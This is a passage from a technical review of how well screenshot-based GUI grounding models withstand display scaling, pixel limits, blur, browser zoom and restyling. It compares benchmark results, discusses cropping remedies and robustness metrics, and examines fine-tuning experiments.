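The effect of display scaling depends on the screen's resolution. If a user changes a 1920 by 1080 screen from 100% to 150% scaling, every element becomes 1.5 times as wide and high in pixels, and less fits on the screen. This resembles a browser zoom of 150%, except that toolbars and the taskbar grow too. But a 3840 by 2160 screen at 200% has the same layout as a 1920 by 1080 screen at 100%, drawn in finer detail. If a program shrinks both screenshots to 1280 by 720, the model receives almost the same image.

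Changing only the text size leaves pictures and most icons unchanged. Lines wrap at different points, and a button may keep its size or shrink with its label.

### A pixel limit compared with classic corruptions

In *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, Zhao, Chen and Wang tested two grounding models, OS-Atlas-Base-7B and UGround-V1-7B, on ScreenSpot-V2, a set of phone, desktop and web screenshots where each target is either text or an icon. Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, color jitter and contrast changes did little harm to either model. The largest loss was 5.27 points, for OS-Atlas with blur.

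Limiting the number of pixels did far more harm. The paper gives the lowest limit as "256x784 pixels", which is almost certainly a total of 200,704 pixels rather than a width and height. That total equals 256 visual tokens of 28 × 28 pixels each, and Wang and colleagues write their own pixel limits in the same form, for example 16384 × 28². It also equals 448 × 448, the input size of Qwen-VL. Qwen-VL is the base model of SeeClick, an older grounding model, and Zhao, Chen and Wang call their lowest limit equivalent to SeeClick's setting. An image measuring 256 by 784 pixels would squeeze a wide desktop screen into an upright strip.

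Under this limit, a 1920 by 1080 screenshot shrinks to about 597 by 336 pixels. The "Save" button is then about 25 by 9 pixels, which is less than a third of the area of one visual token. 16-pixel text shrinks to 5 pixels.

| Targets | OS-Atlas, full size | OS-Atlas, pixel limit | UGround, full size | UGround, pixel limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, text | 94.14% | 72.41% | 96.21% | 94.48% |
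| Phone, icons | 72.99% | 41.23% | 83.89% | 70.14% |
| Desktop, text | 92.78% | 48.45% | 94.85% | 85.05% |
| Desktop, icons | 66.43% | 26.43% | 75.71% | 55.00% |
| Web, text | 89.32% | 43.16% | 91.88% | 65.81% |
| Web, icons | 78.32% | 37.44% | 78.33% | 50.74% |
| Average | 82.33% | 44.85% | 86.81% | 70.20% |

Both models lost least on phones. OS-Atlas lost about 27 points on phones, 42 on desktops and 44 on the web, while UGround lost 8, 15 and 27 respectively. One likely reason is that phone screens contain fewer and relatively larger elements. When screenshots are shrunk to the pixel limit, an icon 24 layout units wide still measures 20 pixels on a 1080 by 2400 phone screen with 3 pixels per unit, but about 7.5 pixels on the 1920 by 1080 desktop. This doesn't explain why UGround lost so much more on web pages than on desktop software.

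UGround lost an average of 21 points on icons and 13 on text. OS-Atlas lost about 37 points on both, but its icon score started much lower, so it lost about half of its icon hits and two fifths of its text hits.

Some of OS-Atlas's failures probably come from unfamiliarity with small images rather than missing information. UGround still found 70% of the targets, so the shrunken images must have contained enough detail to find most of them. SeeClick, which always works at this size, averaged 52.07% and beat OS-Atlas by about 25 points on desktop text. OS-Atlas and UGround share the base model Qwen2-VL, so the gap between them must come from something later, such as their training data or OS-Atlas's output format, which is boxes instead of points.

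### How much blur alone matters

The contrast between 5 points for blur and 37 for the pixel limit is hard to interpret because Zhao, Chen and Wang do not state the strength of the blur or of the other three corruptions. Blur can be too weak to see or strong enough to erase all small text, so the 5-point result could reflect either robust models or a mild test.

Shrinking a screenshot removes detail, as blur does, but it also makes everything in the image smaller. If a program shrinks the image by averaging, each new pixel in this case combines a block about 3.2 old pixels wide. Averaging over a width w spreads light about as much as a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation (σ) of w/√12, here about 0.9 pixels, so the pixel limit removes about as much detail as a fairly light blur. But a blurred "Save" button is still 80 pixels wide and covers several visual tokens, while a shrunken one covers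 only a fraction of a token. To find out whether the lost detail or the smaller size matters more, researchers could shrink each screenshot and then enlarge it to its old size, which would restore the button's size but not the lost detail.

A test with a stated strength comes from Jahin and Parvez (2026), in *GUI-Primitives*, a set of 994 instructions about spatial relations on the screen, such as the element to the right of "Save". They blurred the screenshots with a σ of 12 pixels, enough to make ordinary interface text unreadable, and compared the result with two other controls on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

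| Image the model received | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| The right screenshot | 22.0% |
| The right screenshot, heavily blurred | 16.7% |
| A screenshot from another item about the same relation | 14.8% |
| A blank image | 6.5% |

Jahin and Parvez conclude from the modest loss of 5.3 points that grounding seems to rely more on overall layout than on reading fine text, although they caution that blur alone can't separate reading failures from other failures. Their controls support a less favorable reading, because the model scored only 1.9 points higher with the blurred screenshot than with a wrong one. Blur therefore removed about three quarters of the benefit of having the right screenshot. About 70% of the items use generated screens with a fixed layout style, which may make some positions easy to guess. The model also started at only 22%, so its score could not have dropped by many points.

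Heavy optical blur occurs when an assistant in smart glasses views a phone through a camera. *GlassGround* (2026) covers this case with 536 app screens, each photographed with four wearable devices under four viewing conditions. Results on defocus and motion blur may be more useful for these devices than for ordinary screenshot agents.

### Zoom, restyling and smaller text on real pages

GUI-Perturbed, Wang and colleagues' test of redrawn web pages, covers three related 7-billion-parameter models. Qwen2.5-VL is the base model, UI-TARS-1.5 adds extensive training on interfaces, and GTA1 adds reinforcement learning to UI-TARS-1.5. Each model answered direct instructions, which name the target, and relational instructions, which identify it by a neighboring element, both with and without written reasoning. This gives four comparisons per model, or twelve in total, for each visual change.

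The table lists the points lost under each change, averaged over the answers with and without reasoning. A minus sign means the score rose.

| Model and instruction | Original accuracy | 70% zoom | New style | Smaller text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1, direct | 92.8% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GTA1, relational | 65.8% | 7.9 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, direct | 86.9% | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, relational | 45.0% | 4.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
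| UI-TARS-1.5, direct | 91.0% | 6.2 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5, relational | 35.0% | 5.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

UI-TARS-1.5 had four of the nine significant losses from zoom, GTA1 had three and Qwen2.5-VL had two. Restyling caused only one significant loss, which is about what chance would produce, since twelve tests at the 5% level yield 0.6 false alarms on average. An appendix lists a second set of results for UI-TARS-1.5, apparently from a separate run, with zoom losses of 5.6 and 5.4 points. Further training on altered pages did not remove the loss from zoom.

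The relational results may not isolate the effect of the visual change. As Wang and colleagues describe the procedure, their program applies the visual change first and then finds the nearest neighbor to mention in the instruction, so if the nearest element has changed, the instruction changes too. This is most likely in the restyled pages, where elements change order. The direct instructions don't have this problem, and every model still does worse on them with zoom.

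#### Why the null result for smaller text is weak

Smaller text produced no significant loss in any comparison, but the change was gentle. The program sets each font to 80% of its size or to 11 pixels, whichever is larger, so it spares small text:

| Original font size | Smaller-text version | 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|
| 20 px | 16 px | 14 px |
| 16 px | 12.8 px | 11.2 px |
| 12 px | 11 px | 8.4 px |
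| 10 px | 11 px | 7 px |

This rule slightly enlarges the smallest text. The result is therefore weak evidence of what happens when users choose very small fonts, or when a program resizes the screenshot and shrinks text below 11 pixels.

The test could also have missed a small loss. Smaller text turned 267 hits into misses and 233 misses into hits. This is a flip rate of 10.7%, or about 42 of the 390 items in a typical comparison. With 42 flips, McNemar's test reaches significance only if new misses outnumber new hits by at least 14, a loss of 3.6 percentage points.

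Zoom and restyling each flipped about 15% of outcomes, not much more than this mild change to the text did. Many of the flips may therefore come from a general instability that any redrawing of the page brings out. Wang and colleagues do not report how often an outcome flips when a model receives the same screenshot twice, so the share that zoom itself causes remains uncertain.

### Remembered positions or smaller targets?

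Wang and colleagues conclude that the models memorize where elements usually are, and that these positions are wrong once the zoom changes. They observed models clicking on whatever now occupied the target's old position, but don't report how often this happened.

Smaller targets could produce the same loss without any memory. If a model's clicks scatter around the center of the target with a standard deviation of s pixels in each direction, the chance of hitting a target w pixels wide and h high is

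P(hit) = [2Φ(w / 2s) − 1] × [2Φ(h / 2s) − 1]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an invented s of 5 pixels:

| Target at 100% zoom | Chance of a hit | Chance at 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|
| "Save" button, 80 × 30 px | 99.7% | 96.4% |
| Icon, 24 × 24 px | 96.7% | 82.3% |

The loss for the button is 3.3 points, about the same as the actual losses of GTA1 and Qwen2.5-VL with direct instructions. A different s would give a different loss, so the match proves nothing, but it does mean that a drop of a few points is not by itself evidence of memory.

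Several studies have found that small targets are harder to locate. *R-VLM* (2025) reports lower accuracy for smaller elements, and *MedSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of medical software, found small elements the hardest to locate whatever size cutoff it used. In *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025), a model moves a cursor toward the target in steps. Targets that needed extra steps were smaller on average, but screenshot size made no consistent difference. However, these studies compare different elements, and small ones are more often icons, which are also harder to recognize.

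In *ScaleDiag*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by showing the same target at several sizes. On five benchmarks, they cropped each screenshot around the target, keeping from half down to about 3% of the area. A suitable crop turned 24.1% of the misses into hits and only 1.3% of the hits into misses. This is hard to reconcile with a strong memory for positions, because a model that clicked from memory should lose many of its hits when cropping moves the target to the middle of the image, or close to it if the target is near an edge. The test doesn't rule out some effect of position, though, since the crops also remove competing elements and would help a model that tends to click near the middle.

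The restyled pages in GUI-Perturbed also count against the memory explanation. Restyling reorders elements, which moves many targets, yet it caused hardly any net loss. The paper doesn't report how far the targets moved, and a shift of a few pixels would be a weak test. But if remembered positions were the main problem, one would expect at least some sign of it in these results.

A third possible cause is that zooming out brings new content into view. In a post about the benchmark, Wang and colleagues show that UI-TARS-1.5 found a particular flight's "View Deal" button on the original page but, at 70% zoom, clicked a similar button in an advertisement. Most of the errors that Zhang and colleagues found on unaltered screenshots were also confusions between lookalikes. Zooming out to 70% makes such confusions more likely because it roughly doubles the visible area of the page.

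The larger losses on relational instructions are also inconclusive. Wang and colleagues interpret them as a sign that models don't represent how elements relate to each other. But when Jahin and Parvez tested 19 models, the click hit neither of the two elements the instruction could have meant on 60% to 92% of items. When it did hit one, it was the right one 82% to 90% of the time for relations such as left, right, above and below. The models were close to guessing only when they had to tell whether something was inside a panel or partly covered. Most failures were therefore clicks that missed both elements, a problem that smaller targets would make worse.

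Smaller size is the best-supported explanation so far, with extra lookalikes a plausible addition. Researchers could test this with the published GUI-Perturbed data:

- Sort the losses by target size. If size is the cause, large buttons should lose almost nothing.
- Count how many new misses fall near the target's old position, and compare this with the number near an arbitrary point on the page.
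- Enlarge each zoomed screenshot by a factor of 1/0.7. The "Save" button would regain its 80 by 30 pixels but stay at its new relative position, so any remaining loss would point to position, new content or blurred text.

The enlarged image would have about 4.2 million pixels, well below the 12.8 million that the models in the test accept. To study added content separately, researchers could use another method from Liu and colleagues, who placed a screenshot at its original size in a random cell of a grid and filled the other cells with unrelated screens.

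### Which corruption findings carry over

Corruption research correctly predicted that lost resolution would do more harm than ordinary color changes. It was less useful for blur and text size, mainly because the interface tests did not match the strength of the changes.

| Expectation from corruption tests | Evidence from screenshots | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Lost resolution costs more than a color change | The pixel limit cost 17 and 37 points; color jitter cost at most 5. | Supported, although the dark theme in OpenApps is an exception for UI-TARS |
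| Visible change is a poor guide to harm | Restyled pages look very different but lost about 1 point on average; zoomed pages lost 5. | Supported |
| Heavy blur is among the most harmful changes | Blur cost about 5 points in two tests. | Unclear, because one test doesn't state its strength and the other started from a very low score |
| A shrunken screenshot is worse than text the software draws equally small | The pixel limit cut text to about a third of its size, and the font change to 80% at most. | Untested at equal sizes |
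| Accuracy drops steeply once text becomes too pale | Contrast changes cost at most 5 points, at an unstated strength. | Untested |

The first row compares a severe pixel limit with color changes of unknown strength, so the difference in points doesn't show how the two compare in general. A model that accepts a few million pixels won't shrink an ordinary screenshot to 200,704 pixels unless a developer sets such a limit. The finding matters most to developers who shrink screenshots to save money and to users of small models with low pixel limits.

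A developer might also shrink screenshots to 70% as an easy substitute for testing browser zoom. That would reproduce the smaller targets and much of the loss of legibility. But it would not move targets or bring lookalikes into view, and neither would corruption tests.

### Cropping and enlarging

The usual remedy for small targets is to look twice. The model first guesses a position on the full screenshot. A program then cuts out the area around that point, usually enlarges it, and asks the model again. To convert the second answer to a position on the screen, the program calculates

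screen position = corner of the crop + answer / enlargement

separately for the horizontal and vertical values. Suppose the first guess on a 3840 by 2160 screen is (1500, 900) and the program keeps half the width and height. The crop then starts at (540, 360) and measures 1920 by 1080. If the program doubles its size and the model answers (2020, 1150), the click goes to (540 + 2020/2, 360 + 1150/2), which is (1550, 935). An error of one pixel in the answer now moves the click by only half a pixel.

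The method fails if the first guess is so far off that the crop excludes the target. In the example, this happens when the target is more than 960 pixels to the side of the first guess, or more than 540 pixels above or below it. *GUI-Lens* (2026), which presents a more recent cropping method, makes the same criticism of earlier ones.

BAMI, by Zhang and colleagues, crops the screenshot twice, keeping 50% to 70% of the image each time. In each round, the grounding model proposes two or three candidates, each with the earlier ones covered up, and a second model such as GPT-5 chooses among them. The table shows accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro. The text and icon columns are unweighted averages over the benchmark's six fields, such as office and scientific software.

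| Grounding model | Overall | Text | Icons |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGround-7B | 16.5% → 30.0% | 25% → 44% | 3% → 10% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% → 41.6% | 29% → 57% | 4% → 17% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 40.8% → 51.9% | 57% → 70% | 19% → 25% |
| TianXi-Action-7B | 51.9% → 57.8% | 68% → 74% | 30% → 35% |

The weaker models gained most, and icons remained much harder than text. Not every category improved, and UGround's accuracy on text in computer-aided design software fell from 27.3% to 18.3%. The gains also come partly from the second model. Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of cropping and candidate selection only for TianXi-Action, where cropping alone raised accuracy to 55.2% and candidate selection alone raised it to 54.3%.

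Cutting away too much does harm. BAMI worked best when each crop kept more than 40% of the image, and further rounds after the second made it worse. *ScaleDiag* offers a more flexible rule based on how much of the view the target fills. The misses that cropping rescued typically turned into hits once the target filled 0.32% of the view (the median), though some needed less and others more. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, this would mean:

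| Target | Share of the full screenshot | Crop in which it fills 0.32% |
|---|---|---|
| "Save" button, 80 × 30 px | 0.12% | 1155 × 650 px |
| Icon, 24 × 24 px | 0.03% | 566 × 318 px |

The button needs a crop with 60% of the original width and height, which is within BAMI's range, while the icon needs about 30%. An agent can't apply the rule directly because it doesn't know the target's size in advance. It could try a closer crop when the instruction refers to a small icon.

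Liu and colleagues centered their crops on the correct answer, which no real agent could do, and about three quarters of the misses still remained. Better cropping alone therefore can't solve GUI grounding. Asking the model eight times instead of once also had limited benefit. Picking a correct answer whenever there was one among the eight would have added 5.1 to 11.0 points, but picking the most central answer added almost nothing.

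Cropping helps most when a model receives very few pixels. In the *GUI-Lens* tests, one model that receives each screenshot at about 0.65 megapixels improved from 7.5% to 69.5%, and GLM-5.3-Flash improved from 18.3% to 77.5%. The method also supplies recognized text labels as reference points, so not all of the gain comes from the enlarged view. *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* (2026), which repeats the search inside the model, also found its largest gains mostly among small targets.

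Other methods differ in how they choose the area to zoom into and how many times they zoom. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) trains the model to narrow its focus step by step and brings UI-TARS-1.5-7B to 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, only slightly above the 51.9% that BAMI reaches without training the grounding model. *Zoom in, Click out* (2025) shows cases where a third or fourth zoom corrected earlier misses, so BAMI's limit of two rounds is not always enough. *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the crop to each case. *RankGround* (2026) uses a small model to choose the region, so the large model has to run only once.

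Newer models need this help less. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B on ScreenSpot-Pro, where it reached 70.1% from the full screenshot, well above BAMI's best result. But it found only 50.2% of the icons, compared with 82.4% of the text.

Cropping can restore detail only if the original screenshot contains it. If a program has shrunk a 4K screenshot, a crop from the full-size version recovers the sharp letters. At 70% browser zoom, the letters are already small in the original screenshot, so enlarging a crop adds no detail. Enlarging still makes the target easier to hit, but an illegible label may stay illegible. If the agent can use the keyboard, it is simpler to reset the browser to 100% zoom before starting.

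## Whether a more robust model makes a more robust agent

Cropping works around a model's weaknesses. A developer could instead choose a model that does well on corruption tests, or train one to tolerate changed screens. To judge whether either would help, researchers need a measure that separates robustness from accuracy.

### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compare two example models. Model A scores 80% on unchanged images and 75% on changed ones, while Model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the changed images, but its score drops by 14 points and A's by only 5. Ranking the models only by their scores on changed images ignores this difference, but ranking them only by the drop isn't fair either, because a model with a low score has fewer points to lose.

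Their solution is to compare each model with ordinary models of the same accuracy:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here ρ is the effective robustness of model f, acc₁ is its accuracy on unchanged images, and acc₂ is its accuracy on changed ones. The function β gives the acc₂ expected of an ordinary model with the same acc₁. Taori and colleagues estimated β from 78 image classifiers trained without any special robustness method, by converting the accuracies to log-odds and fitting a straight line.

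Suppose the line shows that a change cuts the odds of a correct answer, accuracy / (1 − accuracy), to 60% of their old value. This baseline is invented, but the accuracies are those of models A and B:

| | Unchanged images | Odds | Expected odds after the change | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 4 | 2.4 | 70.6% | 75% | +4.4 points |
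| Model B | 90% | 9 | 5.4 | 84.4% | 76% | −8.4 points |

A training method can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both original and changed images. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is accuracy on changed images with the method minus accuracy without it. For example, networks trained to resist adversarial alterations had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on one set of neighboring video frames. But the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points, so the ordinary network was still the better choice.

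### The dispute over synthetic and natural changes

Researchers argued about whether corruption results carry over to other photographs before anyone asked whether they carry over to screens. Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. They called a change synthetic if a program had altered an existing image, and natural if the images were unaltered but came from a different source. One natural change is the switch to ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

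Effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average over all corruptions. Yet models trained on brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness on the natural sets. Performance on a corruption can therefore help identify robust models even if training on that corruption doesn't make them robust. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped in several of the natural tests, and it did not always help. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the accuracy loss from 8.6 points to 7.5.

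*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) argued that this was too pessimistic. The researchers collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions also helped on these. They also tested augmentation methods, which add altered copies of images to the training set. Among these methods, AugMix layers simple alterations such as shifts and reduced color depth, while DeepAugment passes each image through a second network with altered internal values.

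The table shows the results for ResNet-50. The first two rows give accuracy in percent, and the last two give mean average precision, a score for photographs that can show several pieces of clothing.

| Natural change | Unchanged, no augmentation | Changed, no augmentation | Changed, AugMix | Changed, DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 92.1 | 36.1 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
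| Shop fronts in France, after training on North American ones | 72.8 | 43.3 | 44.6 | 40.9 |
| Clothing that appears small | 77.6 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 38.3 |
| Clothing at medium zoom | 77.6 | 48.7 | 49.0 | 49.5 |

With both methods together, accuracy on the renditions rose to 46.8%. Taori and colleagues examined the same models and agreed that the combination gave substantial effective robustness on this set (11.2 points). By then the two groups disagreed more about how far to generalize from the numbers than about the numbers themselves. The third row is discouraging for screenshot agents, because augmentation did nothing for small clothing, and small targets are probably why browser zoom hurts.

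Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offer an explanation that fits both sides. They took nine simple alterations, formed all 512 possible subsets and trained a network on small photographs with each one. Then they measured how close each training scheme came to each test corruption:

d = min ‖f(a) − f(c)‖

In this formula, f describes how an alteration changes the features a reference network extracts from an image, averaged over many images. For the corruption c, the researchers also average over many random versions. The minimum is over the alterations a that they sampled from the training scheme, so only the closest one counts. A smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

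Training with shifts and other geometric changes, for example, reduced errors on motion blur, even though none of the nine alterations was motion blur. Overlaid copies of a shifted image look much like a blur. Color changes did not reduce these errors. When the training set mixed motion blur with impulse noise, even a very small share of noisy images kept the error on noisy images low. But popular augmentation methods lost much of their advantage when Mintun and colleagues built new corruptions that were deliberately unlike those in ImageNet-C.

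For interfaces, this suggests that training on inverted screenshots could help with dark themes, and training on shrunken screenshots could help with pixel limits. But changing a finished screenshot's pixels doesn't produce anything like a page that moves its navigation into a closed menu. Nobody seems to have measured these distances for screenshots, though measuring them would require little more than a set of pages in two themes and a reference network.

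### Rankings among vision-language models

The older results concern classifiers with fixed categories. Vision-language models train on much larger and more varied data, which was the only remedy that Taori and colleagues found promising. Their robustness still varies, and accuracy doesn't predict it well. Cheng and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on clean text images don't necessarily keep more of it under corruption. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a similarly weak link between clean accuracy and robustness from MMRobustBench, a test with 14 corruptions and seven question sets. It also cites a comparison of 84 CLIP models, which match images with text, where the vision encoder's design strongly affected how much blur reduced performance.

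In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), smaller patches and higher input resolution improved robustness in some fields of application but not in others. Both ought to help with small icons, but these mixed results are a reason to measure the benefit on screens.

Saxena and colleagues tested the same nine models on two sets of questions under the same corruptions, so their results allow a direct check. The table ranks the models from most robust (1) to least robust (9) by two measures: mCE, which is a model's total errors relative to those of a reference model, and the average share of the images' benefit that a corruption destroys.

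| Model | mCE, MMBench | mCE, MMMU-Pro | Share lost, MMBench | Share lost, MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Molmo2-8B | 4 | 7–8 | 3 | 2 |
| Molmo2-4B | 5 | 7–8 | 5 | 4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

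By mCE, InternVL3.5-14B ranks first on one set of questions and seventh on the other. The rank correlation between the two sets' mCE scores is only about 0.2. Most of this difference has little to do with corruption, because on each set the mCE ranking closely follows the ranking on unchanged images (a rank correlation of about 0.85). Some models are better at perception and others at academic questions.

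The two columns for the share lost match more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.55, so a model may have some general robustness that carries over from one task to another. But Qwen3-VL-4B ranks first on MMMU-Pro partly because it hardly uses the images there.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't follow parameter count, and this is true across model families. Molmo2-4B lost a smaller share of its score on MMBench than InternVL3.5-14B, which is more than three times as large. But within each of the three families with several sizes, the largest model lost the smallest share on MMBench. The same was true of InternVL and Molmo on MMMU-Pro, while the largest Qwen model lost the largest share in its family. A developer who has already chosen a family may therefore gain some robustness from a larger version, but size is a poor guide for choosing between families.

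A small loss can also be a sign of a weak model. *Response Wide Shut?* compares the harm from corruption at several points inside a model and finds less harm in the answers than in the visual features. The answers only appear robust because visual information doesn't reach them well even when the image is clean. Among screenshot agents, LLaVA-1.6 lost one point in the dark theme of OpenApps, but it had completed only 2% of the tasks in the light theme.

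*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* reports that, across 13 models, accuracy can rise under mild corruption because some wrong answers flip unstably to right ones. At the same time, the models' confidence matches their correctness less well. A ranking based on accuracy under mild corruption may therefore favor the wrong model.

### From model rankings to agent rankings

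No published study seems to have tested the same models on both image corruptions and redrawn themes or zoom levels, though a more thorough search might find one. AgentHijack, which *RealGUINoise* describes as adding common corruptions to desktop tasks, would be a good place to look. The existing tests have few models in common. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is in both the text benchmark by Cheng and colleagues and GUI-Perturbed, the zoom and style test by Wang and colleagues. GUI-Perturbed includes none of the models that Saxena and colleagues tested, and neither of the two grounding models that *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* tested under noise, blur and pixel limits.

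Running a handful of models through both kinds of test wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose nine models have a correlation of r = 0.6 between their two robustness scores. A standard way to find the uncertainty converts r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. Here z is 0.69, and the 95% interval is 0.69 ± 1.96/√6, or −0.11 to 1.49. Converted back, that is a correlation anywhere between −0.1 and 0.9. The corruption scores could be worthless for choosing an agent or nearly perfect.

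| Number of models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 9 | −0.1 to 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 50 | 0.4 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

These intervals assume that the models are independent. The three sizes of Qwen3-VL share a design and probably much of their training data, so they count as fewer than three independent models. Taori and colleagues had more than 100 models, so they could call a correlation of 0.24 weak with some confidence.

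A useful study would need at least 20 models from many families. It could apply corruptions to the original GUI-Perturbed screenshots and compare each model's losses with its losses on the redrawn versions. Researchers should correlate effective robustness, not raw accuracy. The study would take fairly little compute, because each test item needs only one screenshot and one answer.

Even a reliable ranking of models would leave out the rest of the agent. *RealGUINoise* tested seven agent frameworks on 207 web and mobile tasks with disturbances such as pop-ups, delays and misleading labels. Six of the frameworks used GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's own used Claude Opus 4.8. The share of tasks completed at least once in three attempts fell in every framework, with relative drops from 13.8% to 78.6%. The model can't explain a spread this wide when six of the seven frameworks shared it. Part of the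 spread may come from the tasks, since two of the frameworks ran on phones and five on the web.

*AppAgent-Claw* (2026) shows that fallback methods can keep an agent working when its first method fails. The system replays recorded tasks, looking for each element first with an image template saved in light mode, then with two other methods. In dark mode the templates' success rate fell from 74.4% to zero, and the third method found nearly all the elements instead. All nine test runs still finished, although a corruption test of the template matcher alone would have predicted complete failure. The runs covered only three tasks, replayed on the same machine, so they are weak evidence about unfamiliar software.

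### What GUI training changed

The best evidence on training comes from the three models in GUI-Perturbed (Qwen2.5-VL, UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1), because each builds on the one before. UI-TARS-1.5 had supervised training on interfaces, in which it learned to reproduce correct answers. The published recipe for its predecessor, UI-TARS, used about 50 billion tokens, including 18.4 million labeled interface elements. GTA1 added reinforcement learning that rewarded each click that landed on the target.

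With direct instructions, which name the target, each stage of training raised accuracy at both zoom levels. A user who browses at 70% is better off with GTA1 than with either of the others. Yet none of the training removed the loss from zooming out. If Qwen2.5-VL's own loss serves as the baseline, zoom cuts the odds of a hit to 77% of their old value, and both of the later models fall short of what their accuracy at normal size would lead one to expect:

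| Model | Expected accuracy at 70% zoom, direct instructions | Actual accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (baseline) | 83.6% | 83.6% | 0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 88.6% | 84.9% | −3.7 points |
| GTA1 | 90.8% | 89.2% | −1.6 points |

A single model is a weak baseline, however, and the differences could be due to chance. Each zoom loss has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, estimated from the number of outcomes that flipped. The GUI-trained models were more accurate and showed no sign of greater effective robustness, but the data don't show that GUI training made them more fragile.

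When instructions identified the target by its neighbor, UI-TARS-1.5 scored ten points lower than the model it started from, while GTA1 scored higher than that starting model. Wang and colleagues think this suggests that supervised training can weaken spatial reasoning and that reinforcement learning with a click reward teaches it better. The results are consistent with that explanation, but the training stages also used different data, which could account for the changes.

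### Fine-tuning on varied screens

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the weakness through training. They borrowed domain randomization from robotics, where a simulator varies its textures, lighting and colors so that a robot doesn't come to depend on any of them. They applied the idea to saved web pages, which they re-rendered with random styles, smaller text or 70% zoom, and used a larger model to filter out unsuitable examples.

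They trained UI-TARS-1.5 with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, the model uses

W + B × A

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank. With rank 8, a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million fixed weights and only 8 × (4,000 + 4,000) = 64,000 trainable ones. In this experiment, the trainable weights came to 0.042% of the model, or roughly 3 million of 7 billion.

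Three runs used 6,500 examples each, and two used 24,935. Another run used 25,000 ordinary examples from five existing datasets, to check whether the redrawn pages were the problem. The table shows each model's accuracy on the original test pages, averaged over both types of instruction, and how many points it lost when the pages changed.

| Training examples | Accuracy, original pages | Lost with zoom, direct | Lost with zoom, relational | Lost with new style, direct |
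|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 6,500, new styles | 63.1% | 5.8 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| 6,500, smaller text and zoom | 63.1% | 5.8 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 6,500, all three changes | 63.1% | 5.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 24,935, all three changes, one pass | 62.9% | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| 24,935, all three changes, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| 25,000, existing datasets | 62.9% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2.6 |

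No run reduced the loss from zoom by more than a tenth of a point. That loss remained statistically significant in 23 of 24 comparisons across the six trained models.

The averages support a milder conclusion than Wang and colleagues' description of the overall result as degradation that grows with more data. Each model gave 1,560 answers on the original pages, so a drop from 63.3% to 63.1% is about three answers. The only clear decline, of 1.9 points or about 30 answers, came after three passes through the larger set. The decline after one pass through the same set was 0.4 points, so repetition may have done more harm than the number of examples.

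Individual results look worse than the averages. The run on smaller text and zoom lowered accuracy by about 3.3 points on direct instructions when the model answered without written reasoning. Training on the larger set lowered accuracy by about six points on the desktop part of ScreenSpot-v2. On zoomed pages, the same training lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 77.2% for direct instructions and from 34.3% to 29.8% for relational instructions with reasoning. Even after three passes, though, average accuracy on zoomed pages fell only from about 57.8% to 55.6%, so some other combination of instruction and reasoning must have improved.

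### Why the question remains open

The fine-tuning result is puzzling given Mintun and colleagues' work. Some of the training pages had exactly the same kind of change as the test pages, and a few close examples should have been enough. Several reasons could explain why they weren't.

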